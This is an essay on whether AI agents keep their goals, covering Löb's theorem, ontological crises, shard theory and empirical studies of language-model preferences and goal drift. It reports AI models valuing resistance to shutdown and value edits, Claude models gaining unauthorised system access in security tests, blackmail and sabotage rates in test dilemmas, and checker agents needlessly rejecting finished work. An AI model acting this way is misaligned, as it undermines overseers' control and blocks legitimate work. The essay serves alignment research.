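1. Before it builds the successor, the machine has to prove that doing so will not lead to a flood.
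2. It can't check every action the successor will take, because it would have to work out in advance everything that a faster reasoner will think of.
3. It does know that the successor will act only after proving, from T, that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must therefore prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, stands in the way. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P.
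6. So the machine can trust the successor's proof about an action only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe. It can't do this for actions it has not yet thought of.

In symbols, Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P, where □P means "T proves P". For example, let P be 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

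This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it as an inability to form trust. It arises even when the machine doesn't build anything, because the machine running tomorrow is a kind of successor to the one running today. One way out is to give each successor weaker axioms, which the previous machine can prove sound. But if the first machine has ten levels of axioms and each successor has one fewer, the levels soon run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but said that these only partly solved the underlying problem. Limits on memory and computing time don't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem still applies.

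The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues avoids the problem because it knows exactly what each possible policy would do. People avoid it too, because they don't demand proof before trusting their future selves. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2024) says he lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem for a similar reason. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that maximising expected value is a better model of an agent than proving every action safe.

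Demski describes two steps in this direction. In one, Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed "reflective oracles", which allow an agent to assign probabilities to its own behaviour and that of similar agents. But these oracles let a computation look ahead to the result of any computation, including itself, which no real computer can do. They also make trust too easy, because an agent that can foresee everything another agent will do doesn't need to trust it.

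The second step uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not had time to work out. It has led to a limited tiling result for agents whose utility depends less and less on actions further in the future. Demski expects this kind of work mainly to help one AI trust another, and only where the AI's values are "entirely pinned down in a strong sense". He wants to extend the work to agents that are unsure of their values, and to people who are unsure of theirs.

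*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption that an agent knows exactly which action will be best for its future self. If the agent's error is at most ε, no change to itself will look more than ε better than leaving itself alone. To guarantee that the agent keeps its design, the error must also shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every change it might make.

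This theory is still far from practice. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no one else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. Meanwhile, engineers have built coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that do well on software tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's test score poorly predicts how well it will go on to improve itself. If test scores poorly predict even later skill, they are unlikely to show whether later versions will keep their goals.

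### When the old goal no longer fits the world

An agent can also lose its goal by learning. In 2011, Peter de Blanc pointed out that designers may define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, its goal may no longer refer to anything definite. He called this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means an account of what exists.

Suppose a machine looks after Marta's river and has a model in which each stretch of water is either clean or dirty. Its utility function gives 1 to clean water and 0 to dirty water. In this model, filtering makes dirty water clean 90% of the time and leaves clean water as it is. The machine then learns some chemistry and adopts a model with three kinds of water: pure, silty, and clear but full of dissolved lead. It now has to decide what number to give the water with lead in it.

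De Blanc considered matching each part of the new model with the part of the old one that behaves most like it. Filtering turns silty water into pure water 90% of the time, so silty water matches "dirty". It leaves pure water as it is, so pure water matches "clean". But filtering doesn't change water with lead in it either, so this also matches "clean" and scores 1. The behavior matches well, but Marta would be appalled to see water with lead in it counted as clean.

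The machine might instead give the water with lead in it 0, or 0.5. The old utility function can't determine which number is right, because the old model had no way to describe dissolved lead. Whichever number the machine chooses, it will be coherent afterwards and will have no reason to reconsider. Reflection can show an agent that its values conflict, but there is no conflict here because the goal doesn't cover this case, which its designers did not foresee.

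Demski thinks solving this problem requires a deeper model of where an agent's ontology comes from, and he calls his own ideas about it murky and speculative.

### Does reflection start from feelings?

Reflection has to start from existing opinions, and Bob could correct his sentences only because he already had some about crime and fairness. Alexander guesses that Bob imagines each crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and picks a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. The homeless man's theft may get the longer sentence because it calls up more vivid images of crime. If this is right, Bob's first judgments come from his feelings, and reflection only revises those judgments.

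Feelings may guide the editing too. Alexander says that Bob would probably be horrified to see a formula describing how he really hands out sentences. If Bob felt nothing about either thief or about unfairness, it is hard to see why he would change his answers. People who agree with Hume that reason alone never moves anyone to act will find this convincing, as will those who share Carruthers's view that pleasure is part of desire.

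But the evidence from Bob is weak because Alexander is only guessing at what Bob is thinking. One commenter on the essay suggests that scale misleads Bob, since $1,000,000 seems a small sum at a hedge fund and $1,000 seems a lot to a homeless man. Another imagines that the homeless man used a gun and the manager used a spreadsheet. In that case, the longer sentence may reflect a belief that violent crime is worse.

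On the rival view, dispositions to rank and choose are enough. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. He likens this to a calculator, which has a procedure for working out sums rather than a stored answer to each one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require the ranking to come from a feeling.

A machine could even reproduce Bob's prejudice. Alexander mentions a possible formula for the number of years in prison: 10 × the amount stolen ÷ the thief's net worth. If the homeless man has $1,000 and the manager $2,000,000, the formula gives

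10 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 years for the homeless man, and

10 × 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 5 years for the manager.

Suppose the machine also has a rule that bigger thefts deserve longer sentences, and gives this rule more weight than the formula. When it compares the two cases, it will find the conflict and change the sentences, as Bob did. It has starting points, a conflict between them and a way to settle it, and none of these needs to involve emotion.

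The machine shows that reflection is possible without emotion, but human reflection may still depend on it. If Alexander is right about Bob, feelings also make Bob's judgments less stable, since he may hand out longer sentences when he is hungry. Reflection could help him discount his hunger, but only if he notices its effect.

Bob would have kept his two answers indefinitely if nobody had shown them to him together. The machine could also apply its formula for years without comparing the cases, unless something made it check. Its designers could schedule a nightly check or build in an alarm that interrupts its work when two important judgments conflict. The alarm would be a simple form of affect-like regulation, even if the machine felt nothing.

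## Do trained AI models have goals of the kind the argument assumes?

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training. The program first predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. Later, the developers have the model answer questions or carry out tasks, score the results, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorems consult a utility function before every action, but nobody writes such a function into a language model, which has only whatever training has produced.

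The training objective is the score that the training algorithm improves, and it need not be the trained model's goal. Suppose engineers train a machine to run the sluice gates on Marta's river and score it by how clear the water looks at noon. They might end up with a machine that aims for a clean river, one that aims for clear water at noon, or one that has no aim and opens the last gate whenever it rains. If all three score equally well, the engineers can't tell from the scores which one they have. They would find out only in a new situation, such as a discharge of colourless lead.

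Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make a similar distinction by dividing a model's systematic error into two gaps, one between its average behaviour and the training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. A machine that keeps the water clear at noon but lets it turn foul by midnight shows the second gap, because it meets its training objective but not the engineers' intention. They also point out that a model that has only learned to predict text is not yet an optimiser, meaning a system that steers towards one outcome from many starting points. They say developers have to train it to act like one, and that optimisers of a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible systems. This rarity matters less than it seems to, because developers don't pick systems at random.

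Trained models seem to pick up tendencies that nobody rewarded. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between a task and the same task at twice the length, and made them do the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference tended to grow with capability. Companies seem to have little reason to train models to avoid tedious work, since many customers buy them to do it. But Wang and colleagues could not test the models before the later stages of training, so they can't say where the aversion comes from. The models may have learned it from text by people who hate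 such chores.

### Why expect a single fixed goal?

The goal-protection argument explains why an agent with a fixed final goal would keep it, but not how a trained system would come to have one. Sceptics question the common assumption in writing on AI that a system would have a goal that its reasoning never changes, whatever else it learns. People can do physics and run companies, yet few seem to have such a goal. They are often unsure what matters, and sometimes change their minds about it in response to an argument.

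One alternative, "shard theory", holds that a learned system's values are many separate tendencies, or shards, that different situations activate. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a high score, so each tendency is tied to the situations in which it scored well. A language model might be blunt when it reviews code, gentle when a user is upset and unhelpful when a request looks dangerous, without these tendencies serving any overall goal.

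On this view, a system could willingly take on new values. Suppose a woman has learned rules such as "don't steal" and "be kind", and must choose a charity to give to. Her rules don't help, so she tries the principle of doing the most good for the most people. She then notices that this principle would sometimes require her to steal. She might restrict it to questions about charity, revise it or drop it. Her old values limit the new one, but they don't stop her from trying it, as a paperclip maximiser's goal would.

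Defenders of the fixed-goal view reply that a mind like this will not stay divided as it becomes more capable. They imagine a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The woman and the wolf want different things, and each spends time undoing the other's work. If the woman is clever enough, she will chain up the wolf or find a cure, or the two might agree on a compromise goal and pursue it all month. Both would gain from one stable goal, even though they disagree about which it should be. More generally, an agent that has large effects on the world must take actions that build on one another instead of cancelling out, and such actions look like the pursuit of a goal.

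The werewolf case works because the woman and the wolf each care about what happens while the other is in charge. The same may not be true of shards. A tendency to comfort upset users may have no bearing on how the model reviews code, in which case the two tendencies would not conflict. The reply is more convincing for systems that developers train on long projects, where the score would drop if one part of the system undid another's work.

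If the defenders are right, a model's choices should be consistent with one another across very different subjects, and more consistent in more capable models, both of which researchers can measure.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported such measurements for 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000, physicists discovering a new particle, and the model stopping an attempt to shut it down. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with one letter. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which their default method selects about 9,000.

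From these answers they estimated a utility for each outcome. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose $5,000 has a mean of 1.0, a mug has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, so the model should choose the money with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

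Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in several ways:

- **Prediction.** They used the fitted utilities to predict choices that they had left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, a model from the company OpenAI, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time. For a program that answered at random, they were right 50.3% of the time.
- **Decisiveness.** GPT-4o favoured one side of a comparison by 90.3% to 9.7% on average. They took this as a sign of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.
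- **Cycles.** They looked for sets of three outcomes with circular preferences, like Marta's boats. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets. In the largest models the rate was below 1%.
- **Gambles.** They compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap between them was smaller in more capable models.

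Coherence rose with capability. Across the models, scores on a broad test of knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the predictions and −0.87 with the gap for gambles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that these become stronger with scale.

Defenders of the fixed-goal view would predict this trend, but better comprehension could also explain it. Almost anyone would rather have $5,000 than a mug, and would rather see a disease cured than get either. A model that understands the descriptions better will give the obvious answer more reliably, so its choices will become more coherent even if only its comprehension has improved.

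The method also partly builds in the completeness it is meant to test, because a model that can answer only A or B cannot express a preferential gap like the collector's. Decisive answers under these rules are therefore weak evidence that the model's preferences are complete.

### Asking in a different way

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries with and without a neutral answer. When it had to lean one way or the other on a four-point scale, it again ranked the countries. When they added a fifth point for "no preference", it chose that point in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal.

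It isn't clear which answer is closer to the truth. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to answer that all lives are equal, and the neutral option lets it give that answer. A person forced to choose between two strangers might also reveal a bias they would deny if asked. But if adding one option to the scale makes the forced ranking disappear, that ranking can't count as the model's settled view either.

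Khan and colleagues found the same fragility in models' answers to survey questions. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. When the models compared pairs of job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning before rating them changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

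Such effects might only show that some questionnaires are bad. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a more substantial change by varying the task the model was doing when it chose. They posed the same question on its own and inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. Five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between every pair of 50 outcomes in all five settings, and the researchers fitted a separate utility function for each setting.

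The models' broad rankings of outcomes changed little between settings. Rankings from any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that put saving a life above receiving money in a news article nearly always did so in a school essay. Finer judgments varied more, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings.

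Rewording the question had much less effect than changing the task. In a related experiment on how Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries, paraphrasing produced significant changes in 10% of tests, while changing the setting did so in 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to its setting, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is weak evidence against the idea that capable models are settling on one set of values.

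Shard theory predicts results like these, but they don't refute the fixed-goal view, because a single goal can produce different choices in different settings. A model whose only goal was to write what readers expect would judge differently on Reddit and at school, just as the person who likes green at weekends and red on weekdays changes shirts while keeping the same tastes. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants. On either reading, the utilities they fitted result from the setting combined with something else, so they are not the model's final goal.

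Even within one setting, a model's answers can fail to fit any utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller's or tenant's tastes to six models and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers $400 for one flight and $300 for another, it should also answer that the person would have no preference between them when the first ticket costs $100 more. The models' answers to the two types of question persistently disagreed, even when averaged over repeated calls. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, this is stronger evidence that they judge value inconsistently than that their own values are inconsistent.

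### From choosing to acting

In the goal-protection argument, an agent acts on its goals. A model gives up nothing by picking A over B in a questionnaire, so some researchers have looked for preferences that affect what models do.

Besides the tedious tasks, Wang and colleagues had their 20 models choose between questions from Quora and similar invented ones, and then answer the question they had chosen. The most capable models were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. More capable models had lower rates of circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). Other things being equal, a model would choose a question with a harmless answer over one whose honest answer would be unwelcome about 86% of the time.

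Some of the rise in coherence comes from weak models that mostly pick whichever option is in a certain position. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation for the Quora questions was −0.60, and the trend was no longer significant on one of the two statistical tests. For a set of workplace tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models in, since a model that always picks the first option really is incoherent. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but ceasing to choose by position doesn't alone give a model values.

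Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In one version of the prompt, the model had ranked that outcome highly (for example, saving 1,000 people of a particular nationality), and in the other it had ranked the outcome low. A panel of other models judged the two entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt for comparison.

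| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Call for greater effort against no such call | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

A promise to fund what the model had chosen made no detectable difference to the quality of its essay, and letting the model reason before writing didn't help either. The models could write better, because a plain request for effort improved their essays. Harmful promises made the essays worse, so the models had not ignored the promises altogether.

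The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Someone who would work hard to save 1,000 lives might not work harder because an anonymous message said that a good essay would save them. Harmful promises did have an effect, which is some evidence that the models believed them, but developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and that habit may not depend on belief. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most expensive models. Still, an agent that ranks outcomes should want the top ones to happen, and the 8,400 pairs of entries contained no evidence that these models did.

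Preferences can also show up in decisions with uncertain results. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models simplified medical cases. The model could say that the patient was ill, say that the patient was healthy, or defer the decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance of illness, and treats a missed illness as costing 10, a false alarm as costing 1 and deferring as costing 0.5. The expected costs are

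0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "ill",

0.2 × 10 = 2 for "healthy", and

0.5 for deferring,

so it should defer. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards, asking each model for its probabilities and decisions and then finding the costs that best explained them.

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%, so a model's account of its priorities is a poor guide to what it will decide. When the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate of the probability, the match rose to 85% to 100%. But the fitted costs also changed, and the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. An agent with fixed costs would learn nothing from its own estimate, so it would have no reason to decide differently.

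### Consistent errors and random ones

Failures are another place to look for a goal. If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele and colleagues measured how far this is true by splitting errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true level of lead in Marta's river is 10 units. One testing kit always reads 14, so its squared error is 4² = 16, and all of it is bias. Another kit reads 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its squared error is also 16, but its average reading is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first kit and 1 for the second.

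Hägele and colleagues usually put each question to a model at least 30 times. They used tests of science and general knowledge, programming problems, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more random its errors were. Harder questions explain part of this, since they take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were still much more random, although they were correct about as often.

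Larger models did not reliably make more systematic errors. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as random as those of smaller models, or more so. Error-incoherence is the random share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance stays at 4, total error falls from 20 to 5, but the random share rises from 20% to 80%.

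Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they note that the training objective in their tests was close to what people wanted, and that systematic error could dominate if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen objective.

Random errors don't show that a model has no goal. A beginner at chess blunders in all sorts of ways while wanting to win. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Consistent errors don't show that a model has a goal either, since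 a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may just have learned the wrong fact. But the randomness does matter for the goal-protection argument, because an agent protects its goal by calculating the consequences of a change, and these models' results vary most over long chains of reasoning.

### What a good fit can show

Suppose someone ranks the 500 outcomes by preference on a sheet of paper, and a clerk answers every forced choice by pointing to the outcome nearer the top. A utility function would predict all of the clerk's answers, and the answers would contain no cycles. If a colleague replaced the sheet with one in the opposite order, the clerk would follow the new one just as coherently. The clerk needn't care about any of the outcomes, and nothing about the ranking prevents it from being replaced.

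A fitted utility function is descriptive, in Armstrong's sense. It summarises the choices it was fitted to and, if the fit is good, predicts similar ones. Successful prediction is informative because random answers would not allow it. Yamin and colleagues say that their method describes what models do, not the mechanisms inside them.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate the utility of each outcome. The probes did little better than chance in a model with about a billion adjustable numbers, but in one with 70 billion they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. So the larger model contains information about how it will rank an outcome. It may also contain information about how most people would rank it, and a probe could be picking up on that. To find out whether the model uses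 this information to choose, researchers would have to alter the information and see whether the choices changed, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion patterns.

Mazeika and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can change a model's utilities. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, collected its preferences, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match them. The model agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of test comparisons before the training and 90.6% afterwards. Its old utilities lasted only until the researchers trained it on different ones. This isn't a counterexample to the goal-protection argument, which doesn't include the claim that an agent can stop its developers from retraining it.

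The argument assumes an agent that judges every option by the same goal, including the option of changing that goal. There is little evidence that language models work this way. Their broad priorities are fairly stable, and capable models contradict themselves less than weak ones. But their more specific priorities depend on the task, and the outcomes they rank highly don't reliably motivate them. If a model like this keeps its values for a long time, it is more likely because training instilled similar tendencies across many situations than because the model calculated the harm of losing them.

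Some of Mazeika and colleagues' questions come closer to testing goal protection. They asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had changed, and larger models were less willing to accept big reversals. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect this, but the models were still only choosing between descriptions. Trhlik and colleagues included a few similar outcomes, such as the model preventing a shutdown or an edit to its values. Three of their five models ranked these outcomes in the same order in every setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's order changed somewhat. Mistral Small 4's changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.40 between its two most different settings, though with so few outcomes, one or two swaps are enough to produce a figure like that. Even a perfectly steady ranking would not show what a model does when its developers start to retrain it.

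## Do trained AI models keep their values under pressure and further training?

Suppose a language model runs Marta's water-testing programme for a year. It might follow its instructions all year, even when the factory's staff complain. It might keep the same concern for honest readings after its developers update it. It might also try to stop an update that would remove this concern. A model could do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

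A model may protect a goal because it has worked out that a change would serve the goal less well. It may also keep the goal out of habit, repeating whatever its training or the conversation so far has made likely. If models protect their goals, those that reason more should resist changes better. Models acting from habit should continue their past behavior even when it no longer serves the goal.

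Some writers doubt that language models have lasting values to protect. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, argues that the models rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt at each turn of a conversation. If so, a model's goals should be unstable, and steady pressure should weaken most of them.

### Managing a fund under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a fictional firm's investments. They used the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model, to instruct the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They set up the market so that the two goals required different stocks.

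Each run lasted 30 simulated quarters, during which messages pushed the model towards the other goal without explicitly telling it to change its own. A model that was supposed to cut emissions might read that competitors were earning more, or get emails from unhappy stakeholders. Once it strayed from its goal, it saw news articles praising its strategy.

Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one without that pressure. If a model put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Under a plain system prompt, every model drifted, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal.

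Adding a few sentences to the system prompt, stating that profit was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, almost eliminated the drift. An agent that wanted profit for its own sake would not have needed these instructions to keep pursuing it. The models may have been trying to work out what the firm wanted, in which case a stakeholder's email was relevant evidence.

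In a harder version, Arike and colleagues gave the model an overall goal of low emissions but had it pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, to see whether the temporary goal would take over. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to the emissions goal after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). Its purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few of the old stocks. Models were generally worse at selling the stocks they already had than at buying the right new ones.

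Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the system prompt was too far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, but it favours the view that the models were acting from habit rather than protecting their goals.

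Something similar can happen in a team of AI agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes result-checking agents that reject work even when it already meets the team's goal, because they put too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt.

### Taking over from a model that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a strengthened system prompt and told the models to maximise profit. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 quarters. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's objectives come mainly from the latest message.

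They then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already led astray for 30 quarters. The new model saw the whole record and managed the fund for another ten. This time the drift score depended on what the fund held:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget.

With $70 in the right stocks and $30 in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 40/100 = 0.3. A model could bring it back to 0 by selling the wrong stocks and buying the right ones.

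Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally made the inherited drift worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned the fund to that goal.

An agent protecting its goal would treat its predecessor's investments as a mistake to correct, but several of these models continued the pattern, as a model acting from habit would. Natangelo's observation that language models keep no internal state between calls may help explain why. A model's only record of what it has done in a task is the text it receives, so another model's record can take the place of its own.

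Another experiment by Menon and colleagues comes closer to separating habit from protecting a goal. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length was much better at switching. If the models had been protecting the old goal, more reasoning should have made switching less likely. The result suggests that the standard version was continuing a habit, although the researchers could not tell whether it had missed the new instructions or ignored them.

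The models that switched may have had a more basic goal of following their current instructions. But obedience to the system prompt does not explain which models resist drift. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked.

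### When keeping a goal means giving up a value

The drift experiments test whether a model keeps a goal it has just been assigned. A model can abandon such a goal because of values it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective at causing drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, an email explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. A model persuaded by this email drifted from its assigned goal, but it may have been acting on a more stable value.

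Menon and colleagues also tested models in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the model to prioritize by medical need instead. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first throughout the 45 steps, with little drift. This counts as success at keeping a goal, but if these models also value saving lives, that value had little effect on what they did.

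Real incidents have raised the same problem. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security tests run without the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". That willingness is almost the opposite of goal drift, because the model sticks to its task and gives up other things its developers wanted it to care about.

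A single utility function would determine in advance how much harm an agent would accept to complete a task. A trained model instead gets its task from a prompt and its values from training, and which it follows when they conflict may depend on the situation.

### What further training changes

The question of whether values survive training is separate, because training changes the model itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried several ways of improving how Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved:

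| Added training | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

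The advice resembled the test least, since a person faced the dilemma and the model only helped them think it through. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had revised each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and when Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

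They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was written to resemble the test. Many of the stories described an AI's inner life as it dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. If these descriptions helped, the model may have learned good conduct partly by learning how a character manages its emotions, whether or not the model feels any. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure the descriptions helped, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

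Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

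These results fit the view that the model's values are a sophisticated kind of habit. The training that carried over best gave the model reasons and a description of a character, which it could apply in many settings. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, whereas an agent with one fixed final goal should have the same goal under any name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, given another name, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like the AIs in the science fiction it was trained on.

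To see whether the improvements would last, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller model more training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But the further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the models were already learning, so it didn't test whether the improvements would survive training that pushed against them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

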